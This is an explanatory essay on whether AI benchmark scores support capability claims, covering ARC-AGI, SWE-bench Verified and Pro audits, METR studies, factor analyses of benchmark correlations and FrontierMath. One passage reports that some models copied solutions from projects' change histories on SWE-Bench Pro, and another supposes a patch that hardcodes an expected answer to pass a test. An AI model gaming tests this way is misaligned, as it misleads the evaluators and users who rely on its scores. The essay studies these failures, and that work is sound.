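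The best commercial models have beaten the half of ARC-AGI-3's private games they have been tested on, provided that they keep their usual memory. This supports a claim that they can learn small, unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people but, as the foundation itself says, not a claim of general intelligence. Unlike most other problems, the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). He was predicting how people would look back on the moment, and an ARC-AGI score can't show whether he was right.

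### Moved goalposts

Each time AI systems have come close to solving a version, the foundation has announced a harder one and said that AGI is still some way off. Critics can reasonably call this moving the goalposts, since the Grand Prize target changed from 85% on the first version in 2024 to 85% on the much harder second version in 2025. The foundation's paper even calls the gap between AI and people a moving target by definition. If that were all it said, no result could ever show that AGI had arrived.

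The benchmark's name also suggests a stronger claim than its authors defend. "ARC-AGI" sounds like a test for AGI, and when the third version was in preview, the project team wrote, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI" (quoted in The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*). A reader could easily conclude that closing the gap on ARC-AGI-3 would mean we have AGI.

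As with tests for dangerous capabilities, failure can rule out an ability even though success doesn't establish it, and a system that passes one easy test may still fail another. ARC-AGI's authors can therefore introduce new tests without contradicting themselves, as long as they never promised that passing an old one would be enough. They explicitly said it wouldn't be, both when they tested o3 and when they launched ARC-AGI-3.

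The timing also helps the authors' case, because they did not invent the later versions to explain away a good score. Work on the second version began in 2022, and the report on o3 already mentioned a third with a completely different format. The authors also have not made the standard for any version stricter after systems met it. The main change to the rules of ARC-AGI-3 favoured developers, as the foundation began to report scores with the companies' own memory settings.

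The new versions also seem to test something the old ones missed. In November 2026 a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may account for some of that gap. Still, ARC-AGI-3 showed that it would have been too broad to claim in 2025 that success on the puzzles amounted to a general ability to learn.

Chollet gave the ARC-AGI series an end point in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. Without an end point, the series would be unfalsifiable. The standard is demanding, and it is awkward to apply because one team's failure to think of such a task doesn't prove that none exists. But he set it in advance, and it gives each new version the clear condition that ordinary people must find its tasks easy.

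ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027, could test that commitment. Faisal reports that its tasks will be about invention and will require new ideas, not just the use of known ones. The foundation is also considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and self-improving AI systems. Most people can easily make small inventions, such as using a coat hanger to reach something behind a cupboard, and a test made of these would continue the series as Chollet described it. But most people have never made a scientific discovery. If the new tasks required one, a model's failure would no longer show that it lacked something ordinary people have, and the charge of moving the goalposts would be justified.

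## Does passing SWE-bench show an ability to do software engineering?

SWE-bench consists of work that programmers had already done because somebody needed it, so its scores seem much closer to practical usefulness than scores on ARC-AGI, whose puzzles and games exist only to test AI systems. The items come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss their projects' code. Users of a project report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

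SWE-bench measures only whether a system can write a change that passes a given set of tests. People also cite its scores to claim that a system can write a change a maintainer would merge, or that it can do a software engineer's job.

### From an issue to an item

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the results. They ran the tests with and without the programmer's fix. If at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it, the issue could become an item. This left 2,294 items.

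The system being tested gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. It submits a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The patched code must pass the tests that the old code failed. It must also pass the tests that the old code passed, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

One item comes from SymPy, an algebra library. The issue is that kernS, a function that turns text into a mathematical expression, crashes when given "(2*x)/(x-1)". According to the error message, the function used a variable before giving it a value. The system has to find the function, work out why the variable has no value in this case, and fix the code. The new test runs kernS on the same text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1).

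OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as a good item because the issue is clear and any correct fix will pass. But some incorrect fixes would pass too. A patch that recognised this one piece of text and returned the expected answer would pass the new test, but the function would still crash on similar inputs. Passing the tests therefore isn't quite the same as fixing the bug, though there is no sign that any model wrote such a patch here.

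The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changes about 33, so finding the right place to edit is a large part of the task. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items. It couldn't browse the project. A search program chose files that shared words with the issue, and at one setting it missed every file that needed editing in almost half the cases. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved 4.8%. Better harnesses later raised GPT-4's score on a 300-item subset from 2.7% to 28.3%.

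### What SWE-bench Verified changed

Some of the original items were nearly impossible. In one, a user reports that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores a setting called "copy". The hidden test requires the function to warn that the setting will be removed, in the exact words the programmers agreed on while discussing the pull request. The issue doesn't mention a warning, and the system has no access to that discussion.

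OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to remove such items. They had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's items, three per item, and discarded an item if even one reviewer found a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the items for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, 68.3% failed the review. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the items that passed.

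GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, partly because the remaining items were easier. But scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible items at every level of difficulty.

SWE-bench Verified is still a narrow sample of software engineering. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 fixes and more than an hour for only 45. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) counts 161 fixes that change only one or two lines.

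By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. In June, a table in R&D World (2026) listed scores of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Why OpenAI stopped using it

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

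OpenAI audited the 138 items (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests for the code-checking tool Pylint imports a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A patch that solves the problem but calls its function something else fails immediately.
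- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One SymPy pull request had fixed three issues at once. The item describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages refer to the audited items, which o3 had not reliably solved. They amount to about 82 items, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of items were faulty, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

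If all 82 items were impossible without inside knowledge, no system without that knowledge could score much above 84%. Yet Claude Mythos 5 failed only about 22 items on the whole benchmark, so it must have passed at least about 59 of the 82. Some of the 82 may have been possible, since OpenAI describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible". For example, a model might guess a function's name from the project's other names. Claude Mythos 5 might also have learned from its training data what the tests required.

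OpenAI found signs of this in its GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called edit_only that the description didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per item. Given only an item's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task and the human fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code change from a fragment of one description. GPT-5 could see the answers while asking, so OpenAI used a second model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed them.

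This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the items or their solutions. It doesn't show how many points they gained as a result, because OpenAI published striking examples rather than the share of items each model had memorised. Knowing Django's history also helps anyone who works on Django. It becomes a problem when someone uses the score to predict how a model would handle a company's private code, which the model can't have read.

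Anthropic has said that it screens for memorised problems and that Claude Opus 4.7 still improves on Opus 4.6 when those problems are excluded. The blogger ddxgz objects in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that Anthropic reported the full score without saying which problems it had flagged or what the score would be without them. OpenAI had some interest in retiring a benchmark that Anthropic's models had led for most of its history, but it published examples of the faulty tests, which anyone can check.

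### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in 2025. It has 1,865 problems from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are secret, and 276 come from private code that Scale bought from startups. The public and secret problems come from projects whose licences require anyone who builds on the code to share the result on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on the code, although they still could.

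Pro leaves out trivial fixes, and its average solution changes 107 lines in about four files. To avoid unfair tests, people added a list of requirements to each problem and, where necessary, the names the tests expect. This would have prevented the Pylint fault, but it also removes some of an engineer's work, since finding out what a vague request means is often the hard part. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that Pro measures how well models carry out a detailed specification, not how well they resolve ambiguity.

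At first the scores were much lower. Scale Labs reported 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1, at a time when most leading models scored over 70% on Verified. Eight months later the best score was 80.3%. Better models may not account for all of this rise, because Deng and colleagues also list GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, with 41.8% on the same public problems. On the startups' code it scored only 15.7%. That code may be harder, or models may do better on projects covered in their training data.

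In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit, in which software flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate review with five engineers per problem put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public problems are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable and described the benchmark as partly a test of guessing what maintainers wanted.

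Faults in Pro can also raise scores. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the public problems was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

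SWE-bench Pro now has two very different sets of scores. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro Leaderboard* (2026), from November, lists a best developer-reported score of 89.9%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Scale's own leaderboard, which runs every model in the same harness, the best score is 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1. The two lists cover different models, so the 28-point gap doesn't show how much the harness matters. Still, a Pro score means little unless the reader knows who ran the test.

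### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is the most direct evidence on the second claim, that a system can write changes a maintainer would merge. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The patches covered 95 of the 500 issues, and all but 31 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged, without being told which patches people had written.

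The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. METR treats this as a measure of how much reviewers' judgements vary, and divides the models' results by it. A model whose patches are accepted for 34% of the issues therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

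The 68% is based on only 47 fixes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's published margins don't include. The main finding doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the gap would still be about 18 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code. The second group is more damaging to the benchmark because the tests had passed patches that didn't work.

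METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The review was also somewhat artificial because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which a real project might have required. The study also found weak evidence that the share of acceptable patches was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the share of passing ones, but this difference mostly disappears when METR counts only the models that led the field when they came out.

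There is some evidence that newer models have the same problem. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the company Snorkel, reports both how often a model's solution works and how often it also meets standards of design and taste. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results from July:

| Model | Basic solve rate | "Tasteful" solve rate |
|---|---|---|
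| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on basic solve rate and last on the rubric for taste. The rubric is weaker evidence than a maintainer's decision, since the people who wrote it may value different things than a particular project's maintainers do. Still, a company choosing a model by its basic solve rate could easily pick the one whose code its engineers would have to rewrite most often.

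### Does AI make developers faster?

A model whose patches need correcting can still be useful to an engineer, as long as correcting them takes less time than writing the code. METR tested this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI tools.

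Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). Many people had expected a clear benefit because leading models could resolve about 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting. The study had only 16 developers, and they knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers would.

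METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), with both intervals including no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because people who expected AI to help most were avoiding the experiment. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer described leaving out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Developers who ran several AI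 agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, since people held back tasks of that kind. The size of the effect remains unknown because no reanalysis can recover the tasks that nobody submitted.

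### The developers' reply

AI companies can reply that models have become far more useful in practice as scores have risen, whatever the benchmarks' flaws. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that one early tester used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, which would have taken an engineering team weeks. Vellum describes a similar claim by the payments company Stripe that Claude Fable 5 made a change across a 50-million-line codebase in a day instead of more than two months.

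If these accounts are accurate, they describe work far beyond anything in Verified. But the developer chose which successes to publish, and readers don't know how many other testers tried something similar and failed, or how much time people later spent checking the result. Migrations also suit AI unusually well, because they require the same kind of change thousands of times and the old code shows exactly what the new code should do.

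The behaviour of METR's participants is less impressive but better evidence, because METR had no product to sell and the developers were giving up money. In early 2025, developers accepted a trial that required them to do half their tasks without AI. A year later many wouldn't, even for tasks they chose themselves, which is hard to explain unless the tools had improved. This doesn't prove that AI makes people work faster. The first group also felt faster with AI while working more slowly, and some developers may find the work less tiring with it. Even so, METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and the reply is probably right about the direction of change.

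The third claim is that a model can do an engineer's job. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.9% on SWE-Bench Pro, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, says that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Anthropic's internal measures also showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI.

Anthropic also has an interest here, since a model that could replace its researchers would require stricter precautions. METR (2026) used five difficult tasks over 10 working days to examine whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company. Anthropic describes its outside testers' findings as consistent with its own. Anthropic's engineers also do unusually demanding work, so a model that can't replace them might still do much of an ordinary programming job.

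The lack of a doubling is compatible with very large gains in writing code. If writing code takes up a share p of all the work, and AI makes that part s times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Dubach estimates that coding takes 25% to 35% of software development time. If it takes 30%, doubling the speed of coding makes the whole process only 1.18 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only 1.43 times as fast. The rest of the time goes to other work, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the result. AI can help with that too, so 1.43 isn't a permanent limit. But SWE-bench supplies the problem and the tests in advance, so its scores don't measure how much of that other work a model can do.

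## Do gains on one benchmark carry over to others?

A claim that a model has a capability is also a prediction about tests the model hasn't taken. If training has made a model better at reasoning, it should do better on both legal arguments and logic puzzles, because both need reasoning. It shouldn't improve much on a quiz about capital cities, which mostly needs memory. If the model improves only on logic puzzles, it has probably learned something specific to those puzzles. If it improves equally on everything, the puzzles may be measuring something broader than reasoning.

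Researchers usually check such predictions by testing many models on several benchmarks and correlating the scores. Benchmarks of the same capability should correlate strongly (convergent evidence), and benchmarks of different capabilities clearly less (discriminant evidence). This table gives invented correlations for two groups of models:

| Pair of benchmarks | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
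| Logic puzzles and legal arguments (both reasoning) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| History facts and chemistry facts (both knowledge) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Either reasoning benchmark and either knowledge benchmark | 0.20 | 0.64 |

The two reasoning benchmarks correlate equally well in both groups, so both would pass a test of convergence alone. But in group B, a model's score on chemistry facts also predicts fairly well how it handles legal arguments. With correlations like these, a developer could present almost any of the four benchmarks as evidence of almost any capability.

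### Hidden capabilities and model size

Psychologists analyse such correlations with a latent factor model. For one benchmark and one capability, it is

x = λf + e

Here x is the observed score and f is the hidden capability, which statisticians call a factor. The loading λ measures how strongly the score depends on the capability. The error e covers everything specific to the benchmark, such as confusing instructions. With several benchmarks and capabilities, the equation becomes x = Lf + e, where L is a table of loadings with a row for each benchmark and a column for each capability. Software estimates the loadings from the scores. If the benchmarks are valid, those that test reasoning should load heavily on one factor, and the others should load on it less.

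Group B shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that size, reasoning and knowledge are unrelated, that all variables are scaled to have a variance of 1, and that each score is 0.8 times the model's size, plus 0.4 times the capability the benchmark tests, plus independent error. Two reasoning benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80, and a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark have a correlation of 0.8² = 0.64, which comes entirely from size. Among models of equal size, the correlations would be 0.44 between benchmarks of the same capability and zero between benchmarks of different capabilities. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because older children are taller and know more words, and comparing children of the same age removes most of the correlation.

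Ryan Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compares the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average person. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, tracking objects as people swap them, and answering questions about a table of penguins. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted by each model's size, measured in parameters.

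A plain factor model found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Size alone explained about 47% of the differences between the tested models on this factor. The plain factor model leaves out size, so the effect of size can easily appear as a capability. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size by making each capability depend on the logarithm of a tested model's number of parameters, plus a remainder specific to that model. Scores rise with capabilities along an S-shaped curve, because they level off near guessing at the low end and near 100% at the high end.

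The structured model's three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, reasoning with some feeling for meaning, and keeping track of many steps. He concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by size, but he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, when he used the S-shaped curve without including size. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. All three factors also still rise with size, and one is more closely correlated with it than the dominant factor was.

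Kearns tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, estimating the models' capabilities from the other 18, and using those estimates to predict the best 20% of scores on the missing task. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that summarises the scores without allowing for error in each benchmark, and 3.561 for model size alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task. The comparison with size is more informative, because the structured model did better on all 19 tasks. Scores on some tasks therefore help predict scores on others, beyond what size explains. The data cover only multiple-choice questions and open models from before March 2025.

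A larger model may do better on most tasks because its size gives it a real general ability, just as older children know more words. Removing the effect of size would then remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

### What real benchmarks have in common

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the strongest check of existing benchmarks so far, Meera Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or whose results depended too much on answer formats, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

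Desai and colleagues found that reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. They also tried to predict individual answers, assuming that a pair of benchmarks measured either one ability or two. Assuming two abilities instead of one improved the predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" were therefore almost no help in working out which benchmarks belong together.

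The method can detect a difference when there is one. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. Assuming two abilities improved the predictions by 0.062.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared target capability did. For example, one multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response tests of refusal. Agreement between benchmarks is therefore stronger evidence about the target capability when their formats differ, since two multiple-choice tests may agree partly because some models are good at multiple choice.

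Comparisons like these can also show that a benchmark measures something other than what it is supposed to. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A new model that does better on BBQ may therefore be better at reasoning but no less biased. According to the study, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

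Epoch AI reports a similar pattern in its benchmarks, which cover more recent models. The median rank correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, though one passage of the write-up swaps the last two figures. Epoch AI warns that these correlations depend on which models are included. One of the benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. Benchmarks could agree much less on how to rank models released within a few months of one another.

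### One ability or many?

Such correlations are the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles item response theory but treats a whole benchmark as one item. If one model has taken an easy and a medium test, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, the method can use the shared test to place both on one scale. This helps track progress over years in which individual benchmarks become saturated. But the index assumes a single capability, so models with opposite strengths can get similar scores. The method also assumes that benchmark scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve. A rise from 130 to 140 on the index equals a rise from 140 to 150 only if that curve is correct.

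A single number fits the data quite well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* computes the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captures about half of the variation and gives every benchmark listed a positive weight. The next best sum is only borderline significant. It is higher for models that are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The paper calls this profile "Claudiness" because the five models that fit it best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

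The essay offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. A company that can afford a million programming exercises can usually afford a million mathematics problems too. Its scores in both subjects then rise together, even if training on one doesn't improve the other.

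Claude's profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, in which scores correlate only because developers train for everything at once. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. However, when researchers gave every model the same training for each of many benchmarks before testing, a single factor accounted for nearly all the remaining differences in scores. If training for everything at once were the only cause of the correlations, equal training should have weakened them. But this result concerns how well models perform after training for a task, not whether they can do it without that training.

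A theory of how capabilities are related, like the theory of human abilities that Freiesleben borrows, might help decide between the explanations. When Ilić and Gignac applied that theory to open models in 2024, they couldn't get its categories to fit. They found a general factor and a second one that mixed reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Kearns argues that theories of human cognition can't simply be applied to models, because models differ from people, for example in their dependence on size. Abilities that are unrelated in people could improve together in models that learn both from the same text. A strong correlation between them would then be evidence against the human theory as a description of models, without showing that the tests were bad.

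Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has prepared for, and checking whether the scores still follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training two copies of a model identically, except for adding a large set of programming exercises to one. If the exercises also improve that copy's legal arguments, the gain has carried over. Correlations between finished models can't show this, because the models also differ in size, data and effort.

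Whether gains carry over matters most for tasks that nobody has tested. If they do, a large gain on mathematics and coding would be a reason to expect a gain on a task such as planning a hospital's shifts. Otherwise, a gain on shift planning would depend on whether someone had trained the model for it.

### Rankings that hold while scores fall

Correlations describe how models rank, and a stable ranking doesn't mean that a model can do a new task. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* (Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase, 2025) distinguishes comparing methods, which requires only relative rankings, from assessing one model's capabilities, which requires the score itself to be valid. Paul uses a similar distinction to predict that models will keep their order if a new version of a test keeps the old structure, but that their scores will collapse if the structure changes.

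The first half of the prediction held for the 264,761 paraphrased questions. For the second half, Paul compares scores on benchmarks with scores on their successors. Scores fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro. He takes these drops as evidence that a high score ranks methods without establishing a capability.

A fall in scores alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a harder test of the same capability also lowers scores. Pupils who average 94% on one algebra exam and 78% on a harder one haven't become worse at algebra. Paul reports that models kept their order from Verified to Pro, as one would expect if both tests measured the same ability at different levels of difficulty. Faulty items in Pro could also explain part of the fall.

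The ARC-AGI comparison is more convincing because ordinary people can do both kinds of task. But the two percentages don't measure the same thing, since only ARC-AGI-3 penalises extra moves. The test set-up also mattered, since OpenAI tripled a score by changing two settings. But a similar tripling would raise 0.37% only to about 1%, so the models tested at launch were probably very bad at the games under any ordinary settings.

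Within months, newer models had closed the gap. Because these were different models, their success on the games doesn't refute the claim that success on the puzzles was insufficient evidence of an ability to learn games. But it does show that a steep drop in scores on a new test is weak evidence of what the next models will be able to do.

Later results illustrate Paul's distinction better than his own example does. In ARC Prize's table, nine models added between October 7 and November 20, 2026 have scores on both the puzzles and the games. The models rank similarly on the two, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Yet Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2% on the puzzles and 99.09% on the games, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Differences in memory settings may have widened the gap between these two models. Still, someone who knew only the puzzle scores could have guessed which model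 would do better on the games, but not that DeepSeek's would fail at most of them.

### Do higher scores mean more useful models?

Most buyers care whether benchmark gains carry over to work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) describes automatically generated benchmarks for particular occupations. Model scores on these benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with scores on GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. In most comparisons, they predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did. This is useful for choosing a benchmark, but GDPval is itself a test with prepared tasks, so the result doesn't show what happens when people use a model in their jobs.

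An experiment with consulting, data analysis and management tasks came closer to that. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports that models trained with more computing power produced better work on their own, but the quality of people's work with the models' help stayed flat from one generation to the next. Each year of progress in models did cut the time people took per task by about 8%, a benefit that a study measuring only quality would have missed.

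*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studies developers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days because of a US export control order on June 12, 2026. The best Claude model still available, Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 developers on GitHub who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Because the developers didn't choose when to lose the model, the comparison largely avoids the problem that people may pick stronger models for harder work.

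Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied developers who switched to a new model when it came out. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the ones they replaced. Across five of these upgrades, the share of pull requests merged changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, developers who switched had 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%).

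The paper's title claims more than these figures can support. Before Fable 5 came out, about 93% of its users' pull requests were already being merged within a week, so the merge rate had little room to rise, like scores on a saturated benchmark. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, so a merge mostly shows that the author was satisfied. The weekly count has no upper limit, but its confidence interval includes a gain of 10%, and it counts a corrected typo the same as a major new feature. It would also show no gain for a developer who finished the usual five changes in half the time and then stopped working.

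The study is still evidence against the assumption that ten more points on a benchmark mean noticeably more finished work. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give models tasks that the older ones could already do. If a team hands over 100 tasks and the old model can do 95 of them, a perfect model can add only five. There was no sign that developers gave the new models harder work, since their pull requests didn't describe more new features or mention more files. A company that wants to know whether a higher-scoring model would help could learn more by trying it and the current model on tasks that staff still do themselves.

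## Is an inference still needed when the task is itself the goal?

As Schlangen noted, some tasks, such as translation, are valuable apart from what they show about the system doing them. Unsolved mathematical problems are another example. If mathematicians want the answer, a correct solution is worth having even if the system found it by luck. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the mathematician Dan Romik calls a benchmark made of such problems "organic", as opposed to "synthetic".

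To claim that a system solved a particular open math problem, you need to check the solution, but you don't need a theory of mathematical ability. People usually want to conclude more, for example that the system could solve other open problems or work as a mathematician, and one correct solution isn't enough to establish that.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in late 2024, is synthetic in Romik's sense, because the mathematicians who wrote its problems specially for the benchmark already know the answers. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the problems private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 version has 338 problems, after an update that dealt with errors in 42% of the originals. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 295 of them and Tier 4, the hardest, contains 43. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest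 take days.

A program compares each answer with the official one, so the answer has to be something exact that a computer can check, often a whole number. A contributor to Tier 4 recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the answer had to have at least about 20 digits. A blind guess would almost never match such a number.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, when earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reports that Epoch AI apologised after one of its contractors complained that contributing mathematicians hadn't known about the link. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions, except for those to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising.

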